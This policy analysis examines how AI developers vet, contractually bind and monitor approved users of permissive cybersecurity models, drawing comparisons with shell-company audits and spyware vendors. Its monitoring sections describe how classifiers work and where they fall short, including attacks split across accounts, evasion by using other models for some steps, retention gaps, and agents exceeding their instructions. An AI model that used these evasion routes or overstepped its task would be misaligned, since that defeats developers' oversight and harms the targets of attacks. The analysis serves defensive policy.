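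### How well identity checks work elsewhere

Nobody seems to have published a test of how many fictitious attackers an AI company's trusted-access programme admits. Political scientists have run a similar test on firms that set up shell companies.

A shell company is a legal entity with no real business. Most are legitimate, but criminals can use them to hide who owns money. International standards therefore require that the authorities be able to find the real owner, which in practice means that the providers who sell shell companies must collect customers' identity documents. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether providers do this. They invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries in the consultants' names to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. In each enquiry they asked for a price and which identity documents the provider needed, but they didn't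 buy any companies.

The researchers assigned the customer profiles at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the profile and not the provider. The low-risk customer came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. All of them wanted confidentiality.

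Of the providers who replied, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The table shows the results for three types of enquiry in the international sample, which included only a few American firms.

| Customer profile | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified ID | Wanted some ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
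| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The corruption-risk customer was as likely as the low-risk one to get an offer with no ID required. The terrorism-risk customer was less likely to get such an offer, but still got some. Providers took some account of risk, since more of them ignored the suspicious customers. But those that answered a suspicious customer were, on the whole, no more careful than those that answered the low-risk one. When the researchers sent a harmless follow-up to providers that hadn't replied, about nine in ten ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with screening.

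Telling providers about the identification rules made little difference. In the international sample, offering extra money for confidentiality cut the share of providers that wanted certified ID from 18.9% to 14.2%.

On average, a customer had to approach about 12 providers to be offered an untraceable company. The figure was about 25 in tax havens and only about eight in rich countries. Several countries that regulate these providers had near-perfect records, which is probably the most encouraging result. Identity checks can work when a regulator licenses and audits the firms that do them and penalises those that don't comply.

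Compliance did not obviously improve over the next decade, although many countries tightened their rules. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) compared the first round with a repeat in 2020–21. The share of enquiries that led to an offer without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%, while the share in which the provider wanted certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so these changes may not mean much. They also quote the president of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards, complaining that most firms take a "tick-box approach", filling in forms correctly without considering the real risks.

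Banks face much heavier regulation but did little better at telling customers apart. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up real shell companies and used them to ask internationally connected banks around the world for accounts. The banks distinguished only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk companies. Their responses also didn't depend on how much money the customer offered, so greed is a poor explanation for the weak screening. The researchers think staff may instead be following the same routine out of habit, whoever is asking.

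AI developers will probably vet customers better than shell-company providers do. A provider earns a fee from each company and rarely suffers if a customer is a criminal, while an attack by an approved Mythos user would be a disaster for Anthropic. Both developers also routinely ask for identity documents, so they avoid the most common failure in the experiment. And an attacker can try thousands of shell-company providers until one is careless, but there are only two main AI developers to try.

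The finding about risk is more worrying, because a reviewer with a queue of applications and a list of acceptable proofs could easily check that the documents are in order without asking whether the whole application makes sense. Apart from the US government's role in Specialized Access, neither company's public guidance mentions an outside body that checks its approvals. A test like the one on shell companies would be fairly cheap to run with the developers' consent and would give a much better idea of how many attackers get through.

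We also learn little from the experiment about forged or borrowed identities, because the researchers only asked what documents they would need. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that got past automated identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces and stockpiled the verified accounts. The group also tricked people into completing genuine checks, then took over the verified sessions. These weren't Anthropic's checks, and a human reviewer looking at a company's accreditation is harder to fool than an automated sign-up process. But for the tiers open to individuals, a valid ID is weaker evidence of who is using the account than it appears to be.

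### What a good vetting process would still let through

Suppose there are 10,000 applicants for access, 100 of them malicious, and vetting rejects 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. These figures are invented, and the 90% is probably generous.

| | Applied | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |

If only about one in 940 approved customers were malicious, that would be an impressive result. But among about 9,400 customers, ten attackers would still have a permissive version of the model. If each were an organisation with Red Team Access, they could have up to 750 users in total.

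Vetting also turns away honest applicants, who make up about 85% of the rejected column. Suppose the developer adopts a stricter process that rejects 99% of malicious applicants and 20% of honest ones. It admits one attacker instead of ten, but it turns away another 1,485 defenders, or 165 for each extra attacker it stops. Whether that is worth it depends on how much damage the attacker would do and how many flaws those defenders would have fixed.

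Rejected defenders may also lose business. In June, Axios described the developers as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because access to their models has become a competitive advantage. The published evidence requirements favour established firms. A good penetration-testing company that is six months old and has no CVE credit or accreditation doesn't meet Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access, while an older competitor may already be using it.

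Fewer honest customers are shut out if rejected applicants can try again, which Anthropic allows after seven days. If every rejected applicant in the first example reapplied once with the same odds, the number of honest customers accepted would rise from 9,405 to about 9,875, and the number of attackers from 10 to 19. But the second attempt wouldn't be independent of the first, because Anthropic could compare the two applications, so an attacker would do better to reapply under another company's name.

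The example doesn't give L directly, because most attackers never apply. If 1,000 people would have attacked with an unrestricted model, but only 100 of them apply and ten get in, then 1% of the attackers have access. But L is the share of attacks, so if those ten are experienced professionals who would have carried out a fifth of all the attacks, L is 20%.

### The case for vetting anyway

Even imperfect vetting makes attacks more expensive. An attacker can replace a free account at no cost. An Iranian operator in the September report, for instance, spread work on malware and phishing pages across free Claude accounts in 16 one-person organisations. Neither company gives free accounts permissive access. Anthropic requires a registered company and some proof of real security work before granting it for exploit development, and each ban puts both at risk. Someone planning a quick theft is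 unlikely to spend a year building a company first.

Vetting should therefore exclude most opportunists, who are numerous. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, which suggests they did not want to prove their identity to Anthropic. Such an attacker might try to steal an approved customer's access, but would be unlikely to apply for their own.

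Vetting also ties activity on an account to a name. If Anthropic or OpenAI finds an approved customer attacking someone, it can tell the police which company holds the account and who applied for it. Even an attacker who used a false identity has left the developer with documents and contact details that investigators can follow up. This probably deters criminals and surveillance vendors who want to stay in business. It should matter less to people working for a government that does not intend to prosecute them.

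## Do contractual limits bind approved customers?

Contracts probably work best on the customers who are least likely to misuse the model. Attackers who lied to get approved have already broken the contract, so its terms are unlikely to stop them. The effect is harder to judge for customers who applied honestly but were later tempted to misuse it. The best evidence about them comes from commercial spyware, which its makers sell to vetted governments that promise in writing to use it properly.

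### What approved customers promise

OpenAI attaches an addendum to its ordinary services agreement. The addendum, which still uses the programme's old name, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets customers use the models only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes". Customers may give access only to their own staff who need it. They may not pass their credentials to anyone else, or share or sell the models' capabilities, without OpenAI's written consent. They are responsible for everything done with their credentials and must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect unauthorised use. Giving false information in the application is a material breach, as is failing to report that the information has changed.

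OpenAI's Daybreak rules limit authorised work to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. They also forbid customers from relaying other people's requests through an approved account (proxying) or building the permissive version into products for outside users.

By default, Anthropic allows an organisation to do internal work, which covers its own code, products and infrastructure, plus any bug-bounty research it does independently. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data.

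Both companies can end a customer's access without going to court. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI has broader discretion and may take any action it thinks necessary for safety or for its business, including suspension without a refund.

OpenAI's customers also agree to cover, without a cap, whatever OpenAI has to pay third parties because of a breach. If a testing firm used GPT-5.6-Cyber to break into a stranger's network and the victim successfully sued OpenAI, the firm would owe OpenAI the money. That gives a solvent firm a strong reason to supervise its staff. It does little to deter an attacker whose company has no money, and a government body is exempt if the law forbids it to agree to the clause. OpenAI concedes on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect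 the identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse.

Respectable customers seem to take contractual limits seriously. Anthropic's original agreements with its Glasswing partners restricted what they could tell outsiders about the flaws Mythos Preview found. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 18 May Anthropic began allowing them to warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities. According to Quartz (2026), the change came amid pressure from lawmakers, including a letter in which Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". This pressure suggests the partners were complying, since there would have been no need to lobby against a restriction they ignored. But the partners were companies like Apple and Microsoft, and the restriction arguably made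 defenders worse off until Anthropic relaxed it.

### Working for clients

A ban on outside work would rule out most penetration-testing firms. Anthropic's second approval, for client work, therefore covers one service at a time, and the company treats three arrangements differently:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate Claude. The client gets finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
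- In a constrained product, clients use defensive software built on Claude but cannot direct the model. Anthropic accepts these only for Defense Access, its lowest tier, and only if it can retain the data.
- Anthropic does not yet approve any product that lets clients prompt the permissive version themselves.

A firm that serves clients without approval breaks the terms and can lose its place in the programme.

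OpenAI handles this kind of work through a partner programme with a similar division. It offers partners either "product integrations", which put approved capabilities inside limited workflows, or managed services, in which the partner's trained staff operate the model themselves. ITPro notes that the partner keeps direct access to the model. The partners include Accenture, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and Pipeline lists red teaming and penetration testing among the jobs they can do for clients.

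These rules stop a client from steering the model, but they give the developer little information about the client. Suppose a hospital hires an approved firm to test its booking system. Anthropic has checked the firm, and the firm has a letter from the hospital. If another company owns the servers and the hospital doesn't realise it, the letter authorises less than it appears to. Anthropic asks how the service runs, who operates the model and what clients receive. It doesn't ask for a list of clients, so it may never learn that the hospital was involved.

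Each extra party adds a statement that the developer has to take on trust. If each of three parties is right about the next one 95% of the time (an invented figure), and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. The finished work can also be dangerous. The firm's report to the hospital might include a working exploit as proof, and the same exploit might work on every other hospital with the same booking software.

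### NSO Group's promises, and its customers'

NSO Group is an Israeli company best known for Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera. According to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021), the company had 60 customers in 40 countries. About half were intelligence agencies, and the rest were police and military bodies.

NSO adopted a human-rights policy in September 2019 and a vetting procedure in April 2020. Staff first scored the customer's country using published indexes of corruption, political stability and the rule of law. They then graded the proposed sale from A to D, based on the product, the agency requesting it and the length of the deal. The score and grade determined how closely NSO would investigate the customer and whether managers or a board committee had to approve the sale. NSO ruled out grade D sales and kept a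 list of more than 55 countries it would not sell to. It says it rejected about 15% of new Pegasus opportunities on human-rights grounds in the year to April 2021. NSO also needed export licences from Israel's defence ministry.

Customers then signed an agreement promising to use Pegasus only to prevent or investigate serious crime and terrorism, to respect human rights, and to report any misuse they learned of. NSO also required someone independent of the operators, such as a judge, to authorise each use. If a customer committed severe misuse or refused to cooperate with an investigation, NSO could end its access.

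NSO's requirements are, on paper, at least as thorough as those of the AI developers, but NSO had difficulty finding out whether a customer had broken the agreement. It wrote that it had "no visibility" into how customers used Pegasus and could inspect a customer's activity only if the customer granted access, which the contract required during an investigation. An investigation therefore usually had to start with an outside complaint, but Pegasus was designed so that its targets would not notice it. NSO stated that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of Pegasus uses. That figure is hard to interpret because people who don't know their phone was hacked can't report it.

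NSO's later figures show that it did cut some customers off:

| Period | Investigations | Customers cut off | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5, from 12 reports | 1 | 2 customers had to accept extra safeguards; 2 cases were still open |
| 2022–23 | Not stated | 6 suspended or terminated | NSO put the lost revenue at $57 million |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 1 customer had to accept training and monitoring |

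The 2020 figures come from The Jerusalem Post and the others from a TechCrunch article, *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*. In 2020 NSO set aside seven of the twelve reports because they contained too little information or clearly didn't concern its system. NSO names no customers, so outsiders can't check whether the customers it dropped were the worst offenders or just the least valuable. Amnesty International (2021) complained that it was unclear whether NSO had begun the internal audits it had promised, or whether anyone independent would do them. Hills points out in *NSO Group’s 2025 Transparency Report Draws Criticism* that the company's report for 2025 left out the number of customers it had rejected or terminated.

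### Journalists, lawyers and politicians

Most of what the public knows about misuse of Pegasus comes from people who examined victims' phones. The leading group is Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto.

*Reckless Exploit* (2017), by Citizen Lab and its Mexican partners, documents more than 70 text messages with links to NSO's systems. The recipients included the journalist Carmen Aristegui, her teenage son, and lawyers for the families of 43 disappeared students. In Poland, Citizen Lab found that the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition senator, had been hacked 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. It also found Pegasus on the phones of a lawyer for opposition politicians and a prosecutor who had challenged the government. Poland's prosecutor general later counted 578 people targeted by the country's agencies between 2017 and 2022,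 though some were presumably real criminal suspects.

The Spanish case is more disputed. Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (2022) found that at least 65 people connected with the Catalan independence movement had been targeted with spyware, nearly all of them with Pegasus. The targets included members of the European Parliament and lawyers. Citizen Lab thought the circumstantial evidence pointed to the Spanish authorities. Spain's intelligence chief acknowledged surveillance of 18 of the targets and said a judge had approved it.

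Many of these cases predate NSO's 2019 policy, but the company was already saying publicly in 2016 that its contracts limited customers to investigating crime. The abuses also continued after it tightened its rules. Citizen Lab and the digital-rights group Access Now found that Pegasus had infected the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador between July 2020 and November 2021, after the new vetting procedure took effect. The Record reports that in 2025 Amnesty International found Pegasus had been used on two Serbian journalists, the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented such targeting in Serbia.

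Better country scores would not have solved the problem. Mexico, Poland and Spain all belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and NSO cited its many EU and OECD customers as a sign of responsible use. It approved sales in the lowest-risk countries without extra conditions. NSO told a European Parliament inquiry that it had sold to 22 agencies in 14 EU countries and had since ended its contracts with two of them. It didn't name the two countries, but most observers assume they were Poland and Hungary. If so, NSO ended the Polish contract only after years of use. AI developers that give weight to accreditations and a well-known name could make the same mistake, by treating a customer's general respectability as evidence about what a particular team inside it will do.

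### Paragon and Italy

Paragon Solutions, another Israeli spyware maker, marketed itself as the ethical alternative to NSO and sold to democracies on terms that barred them from targeting journalists. At the end of January 2025, WhatsApp said it had found about 90 users targeted with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, who runs a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Within days, the Guardian reported that Paragon had cut off Italy for breaking its terms.

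Paragon and the Italian government have given different accounts of the break. Paragon said it offered the government a way to check whether anyone had used its system on Cancellato, and ended the contracts when the government declined. Italian officials said they turned the offer down to protect national security, and that the decision to part was mutual. In June, an Italian parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had used Graphite on Casarini and a colleague with legal authorisation, but found no evidence that they had used it on Cancellato. Citizen Lab then confirmed a Graphite infection on the phone of Ciro Pellegrino, another Fanpage journalist.

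Paragon's decision to end its contract with Italy is probably the best public example of a spyware seller enforcing its contract against a democratic government. But Paragon acted only after WhatsApp had discovered the targeting and told the victims, and the Italian state could refuse to answer Paragon's questions. Ending the contract may have protected future targets in Italy, but it didn't help the people whose phone data had already been taken, and nobody outside the government knew afterwards who had spied on the two journalists.

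### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO shows how courts can reinforce a contract. WhatsApp sued in 2019, after NSO had used a flaw in its service to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 users. NSO claimed immunity as an agent of foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected the claim in what one judge called an "easy case", according to Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm’s Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021). In December 2024 a trial judge, Phyllis Hamilton, ruled that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws and had breached WhatsApp's terms of service by taking the app's code apart to build a modified version. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages.

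In October, Hamilton cut the punitive damages by almost 98% in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025). Appeals-court precedent capped them at nine times the compensatory damages, or $4,002,471, unless NSO's conduct was "particularly egregious". She thought courts had seen too few smartphone surveillance cases to conclude that it was. The final judgment was $4,447,190.

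The injunction in the same order may hurt NSO more than the damages. Hamilton barred the company from reverse-engineering WhatsApp or opening new accounts on it, and told it to destroy its WhatsApp-related code. NSO had argued that the injunction WhatsApp wanted would "force NSO out of business". Hamilton noted that NSO had redesigned its software each time WhatsApp blocked it. NSO's head of research answered "this is our business" when WhatsApp's lawyers asked whether the company still put effort into getting round WhatsApp's security.

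The case also cast doubt on NSO's claim that it only licenses Pegasus and that its customers operate it. *NSO Group’s alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link* (Kirchgaessner, 2024) reported on court documents indicating that NSO itself operates the spyware. That wouldn't necessarily mean NSO knew who the targets were, but if it operates the spyware, it could have built in more oversight.

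The injunction has been hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts, after a Meta investigator found 23 new accounts that resembled NSO's earlier test accounts. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp withheld details of how he found them, because publishing its methods would help spyware makers evade detection. In October Hamilton ruled that, without those details, the evidence was not clear and convincing. NSO has appealed against the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

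An AI developer has a much easier task than WhatsApp in one respect, because it can suspend a customer on suspicion without showing its detection methods to a judge or the customer.

### When a contract restrains

These cases suggest that contractual limits on use restrain a customer when the seller can see how the customer uses the product, loses little by ending the sale, and suffers consequences itself if it ignores misuse.

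NSO did badly on all of these. It said it couldn't see how its customers used its spyware. It lost $57 million by suspending or terminating six customers, an average of about $9.5 million each. The WhatsApp judgment, six years after the lawsuit began, was $4.4 million, less than half that average. The jury's original award was about 18 times the average. Paragon couldn't see how its customers used its spyware either, but an American investment firm had just bought it, and a reputation for tolerating attacks on journalists could have lost it more business than Italy provided.

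Anthropic and OpenAI can more easily see how customers use their models, because every request passes through a model that they or their cloud partners host. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the company may keep and review what customers send to and receive from designated models, even if it has otherwise promised not to store their data. Some customers are exempt, and the next section examines how well the monitoring works. Even a complete record can lack information that matters for contracts, because it can show Claude attacking a server without showing whether the server's owner agreed.

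Either developer would lose little revenue by dropping a six-person testing firm, but much more by dropping Amazon or Microsoft, which also distribute the developers' models through their clouds. If a customer like that broke its contract, the developer would probably try to settle the matter privately, perhaps by cutting off one team. NSO is in a similar position with a large government client, although big technology companies have less reason than an intelligence agency to hack anyone.

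Developers do face penalties, mostly from sources other than contracts. The US government's block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June shut Anthropic out of the whole market for both models for more than two weeks, a far quicker punishment than NSO received from any court. An attack by an approved customer could plausibly lead to another block. Legal liability is less certain. No court appears to have decided whether an AI developer must pay for an attack by a customer it approved, and OpenAI's indemnity clause would pass much of the cost back to any customer able to pay it. The clause makes customers more careful but slightly weakens OpenAI's own financial reason to be careful.

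### How far the comparison holds

Spyware customers are states, which are harder to bind than private firms. A state can authorise its own surveillance, so it can dispute whether it broke the contract, as Spain and Italy did. It can refuse to open its records on grounds of national security, and it usually has immunity from lawsuits abroad. Hamilton left NSO's government customers out of her injunction. The immunity has limits. Citizen Lab records that in 2024 the High Court in London let Yahya Assiri, who alleges that his devices were infected with Pegasus, serve a claim on Saudi Arabia. A private testing firm has none of these protections. It can't authorise itself to attack a stranger's network, and the police can search its offices.

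Pegasus also has no purpose except getting into other people's phones, while most approved users of cyber models want to protect their own systems, so a smaller share of them should be tempted to misuse the models. But NSO had 60 customers to monitor, while Anthropic foresees hundreds of thousands.

The comparison is much closer for governments that use AI models. OpenAI's separate terms for them prohibit using the models for offensive operations, phishing or stealing data. Contractors may use this access only to support the approved government work. These terms are strict for an intelligence agency, whose job may include all three prohibited activities. If an agency broke them, OpenAI could see some of the activity and cut off access, but it might find it hard to cut off its own government, and the agency could classify its reasons.

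The developer of a hosted model can switch off a customer's access, as NSO could, and sometimes did, with its Pegasus spyware. AI developers' advantage over NSO is that they can notice misuse sooner and investigate it with less cooperation from the customer. Even a quick suspension stops only future requests, and the customer keeps any exploit that the model has already written.

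## Can the provider detect and stop misuse by approved users?

OpenAI and Anthropic can quickly cut off an approved user once they know the user is attacking someone, but finding out is harder. Approved users have permission to do much of what attackers do, and some large customers don't let the developer store or read their prompts. These two problems largely determine D in the formula, the share of attacks through leaked access that monitoring stops.

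### From a single request to a ban

OpenAI has described its process in the most detail. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier checks whether each conversation concerns cybersecurity or biology. If it does, a slower model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules classifies the threat the response might pose and blocks the response if the risk is high. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which read the numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. When a pattern suggests harmful output is coming, the output pauses while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue.

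An attacker whose request is blocked can send another, so the developer has to look at many requests together to find the attacker. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes someone who opens many accounts and gives each one a piece of the job that looks harmless on its own. A monitor that scores each request separately for suspiciousness may give every piece a low score. OpenAI has the same concern about Astra, and its list of threats includes stolen accounts and work outside an approved scope "within trusted populations".

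Approved users probably find it harder to spread work out like this, because each extra organisation needs its own application. Both developers also let business customers confine approved work to particular workspaces, roles or projects, which should make it easier to see who is using the permissive settings. An attacker could still use the approved account for only the hardest step and do the rest on another company's model, so that each company would see only part of the attack.

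When an account's activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, make the model refuse more requests, remove the user's access to the cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. Anthropic also combines automated detection with human investigators, which is how it found the 832 accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues.

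Astra has another monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions, for example by deleting data without being asked. This could help an honest firm whose agent accesses the wrong server by mistake. It should do less against a malicious customer, whose agent is following instructions when it attacks. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step. For some requests sent through OpenAI's API, the monitor can raise an alert but can't link the requests or pause the work.

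### What approval relaxes

Approval relaxes blocking much more than monitoring. The Astra system card states that trusted-access programmes do not remove monitoring or permit the highest-risk kinds of help, but they allow approved users some work that the classifiers block for everyone else, such as large-scale automated searches for vulnerabilities and the development of exploit chains. OpenAI's August announcement is less precise. It says that Daybreak Blue "removes" the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, which could give the impression that nobody monitors its use.

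Even the lower tier, Blue, gives users much more help with simpler exploits. In OpenAI's tests, Sol with Blue access would create 90% of proof-of-concept exploits (minimal ones that show a flaw is real), up from 5%, and do 66% of red-teaming tasks, up from 8%. Blue made almost no difference in the August test, but that test used more advanced requests. Individuals with Blue access can therefore get more offensive help than the August test suggested, although not the most advanced kind.

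In Daybreak Red, the model's own refusals stop very little, so OpenAI must rely mainly on monitoring, the remaining blocks and its power to suspend accounts. OpenAI tells approved customers that it may still block their requests, slow them or reroute them to another model if the work looks abusive or too ambiguous.

Anthropic adjusts cyber safeguards for approved users according to their tier, but keeps its safeguards for other fields, such as biology, in place. It forbids requests with stated malicious intent in every tier. This rule should catch careless attackers, but others will not state their intent.

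### Why a test and an attack look alike

Suppose an approved firm's log shows Claude getting into a company's web server through an unpatched flaw, collecting passwords and using them to reach a second computer. These steps are routine for both penetration testers and thieves.

This makes some of Anthropic's best warning signs less useful. Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement, like the step to the second computer here, was the strongest marker of a dangerous account. Accounts that used the model for it averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Copying stored passwords and planting hidden control pages on web servers were also much more common among the highest-risk actors. But red teams do all of this with permission. A detector that relied on these signs would do much worse among approved customers than among ordinary users, few of whom have any reason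 to move through a company's network.

The evidence that separates the two is mostly outside the log:

- **Ownership of the target.** An analyst can look up who registered a web address or runs a block of internet addresses. But many companies rent their servers, and a testing firm's targets belong to its clients anyway.
- **Scope documents.** A proper test has a written authorisation that names the systems, the dates and the permitted methods. An analyst could compare it with what the model did.
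- **What happens to the data.** A tester usually takes just enough to prove that access was possible, and then writes a report. A thief copies as much as possible and may ask the model to pick out the valuable parts.

Scope documents are probably the most useful of these, but the analyst may not have them. When red teams apply, Anthropic asks them to confirm that their tests are authorised, but its programme rules don't require them to send in the authorisation for every test. If Claude appears to be attacking a hospital, the analyst would probably have to ask the customer for the paperwork, which a dishonest customer could forge. Calling the hospital would be a better check, but companies often keep red-team exercises secret from their own security staff, so the analyst would need to reach someone who would know about the exercise.

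What a user does with data can leave clear evidence in the log, especially if they ask the model to draft a ransom note, but this evidence tends to appear after the data has been stolen.

OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to specify which systems are authorised and to enforce those limits through permission settings. This should prevent some accidents at honest firms, but a dishonest firm can set the permissions to include its victims' systems.

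### Eight attackers and 94 false alarms

The earlier vetting example ended with 10 malicious and 9,405 honest customers. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the honest ones each month (both rates are invented).

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Honest | 9,405 | 94 | 9,311 |

Only about one alarm in 13 identifies actual misuse, even though the monitor wrongly flags just 1% of honest customers, because honest customers far outnumber those who misuse the model.

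If each alarm takes four hours to investigate, the 102 alarms would take 408 hours, or the full-time work of two or three analysts. With 200,000 approved accounts and the same proportions, the developer would need more than 50 analysts. Companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford that, but they might struggle to find 50 people who can tell a skilled red team from a skilled criminal. An analyst who clears a dozen honest firms for every attacker may also start to expect innocent explanations.

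With a 1% monthly false-alarm rate, about 11% of honest customers, or more than 1,000, would trigger at least one alarm in a year if the errors were independent from month to month. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the firms that test most aggressively, which also most need a permissive version.

The developer then has to decide what to do before the investigation is finished. Suspending every flagged account would stop eight attackers but also cut off 94 defenders, some of whom may be responding to a break-in. If the developer waits, the attackers can keep working. As a compromise, it could pause the suspicious task or temporarily tighten the account's limits, and OpenAI's range of penalties allows for something like this. The developer could also make the monitor less sensitive. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% and the detection rate to 50%, there would be about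 nine false alarms, but five attackers would go unnoticed.

Honest customers may find it awkward to prove that blocked work was legitimate. OpenAI tells approved users to contact support if their clearly defensive work is blocked, and to include the error message and request ID. It also tells them not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless it asks for them through an approved channel. That rule is sensible, but a testing firm may need to reveal its client's name and contract to show that the work was authorised.

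### Who lets the developer keep the evidence

Analysts can investigate only stored conversations. Under zero data retention, the provider can score each request as it passes through but can't compare it with others later. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* therefore applied the 30-day storage rule for Mythos-class models even to business customers who previously had zero retention. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

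Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. In August OpenAI offered them an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described as a way to compete with Anthropic. In September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it said it had designed with more than 100 customers. The two companies compete for the same banks and hospitals, so each has a commercial reason to see less of what its customers do.

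The table shows the main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and outputs are kept | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard retention | With Anthropic or a cloud company, for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, retention exemption | Not kept | Nobody |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |
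| OpenAI, standard retention | With OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI reviewers, in some cases |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | The customer's staff |

Anthropic requires everyone in its Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention, except that organisations already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme with zero retention for their internal work. Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is ready, so some approved users may currently have a permissive version and no stored logs. These users are probably large, well-known organisations with little reason to attack anyone. But if a rogue employee at one of them misused the model slowly, over many ordinary-looking requests, Anthropic would have little to investigate.

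OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, but customers can get it separately. A project with zero retention must set up Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI doesn't mention this requirement for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### What the private systems let the developer see

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that automated systems will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including offensive cyber work and stolen credentials. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose own staff investigate, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

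Alerting the approved organisation could work well against a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, because the employer wants to catch them and knows which tests it has authorised. It is a poor way to catch a company whose owners are the attackers, since they receive the alert. Anthropic doesn't explain in its announcement whether it would also act on a serious alert itself.

OpenAI's system gives the developer a little more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks across related interactions that send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI can act on the alert even if a malicious company ignores it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI believes this will let it serve its most advanced models safely without retaining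 business customers' data.

For most customers, an alert labelled something like "exploit development, high severity" would be a good reason to act, but for a Daybreak Red customer it might describe routine work. OpenAI's staff can't read the prompts to see whose system the exploit was for unless the customer shares them. An honest customer would probably share them in an appeal, and a refusal would be suspicious, though a bank or law firm might refuse for legal reasons. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of private safety systems in general.

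OpenAI has a stronger option called Safety Retention. If it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, then store and read the content its classifiers flag. But it notifies the customer in writing beforehand, and an attacker who received that notice would presumably stop using the account for anything incriminating. That might end the misuse, but OpenAI would lack the evidence it needed to identify the victims.

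### Models sold through cloud companies

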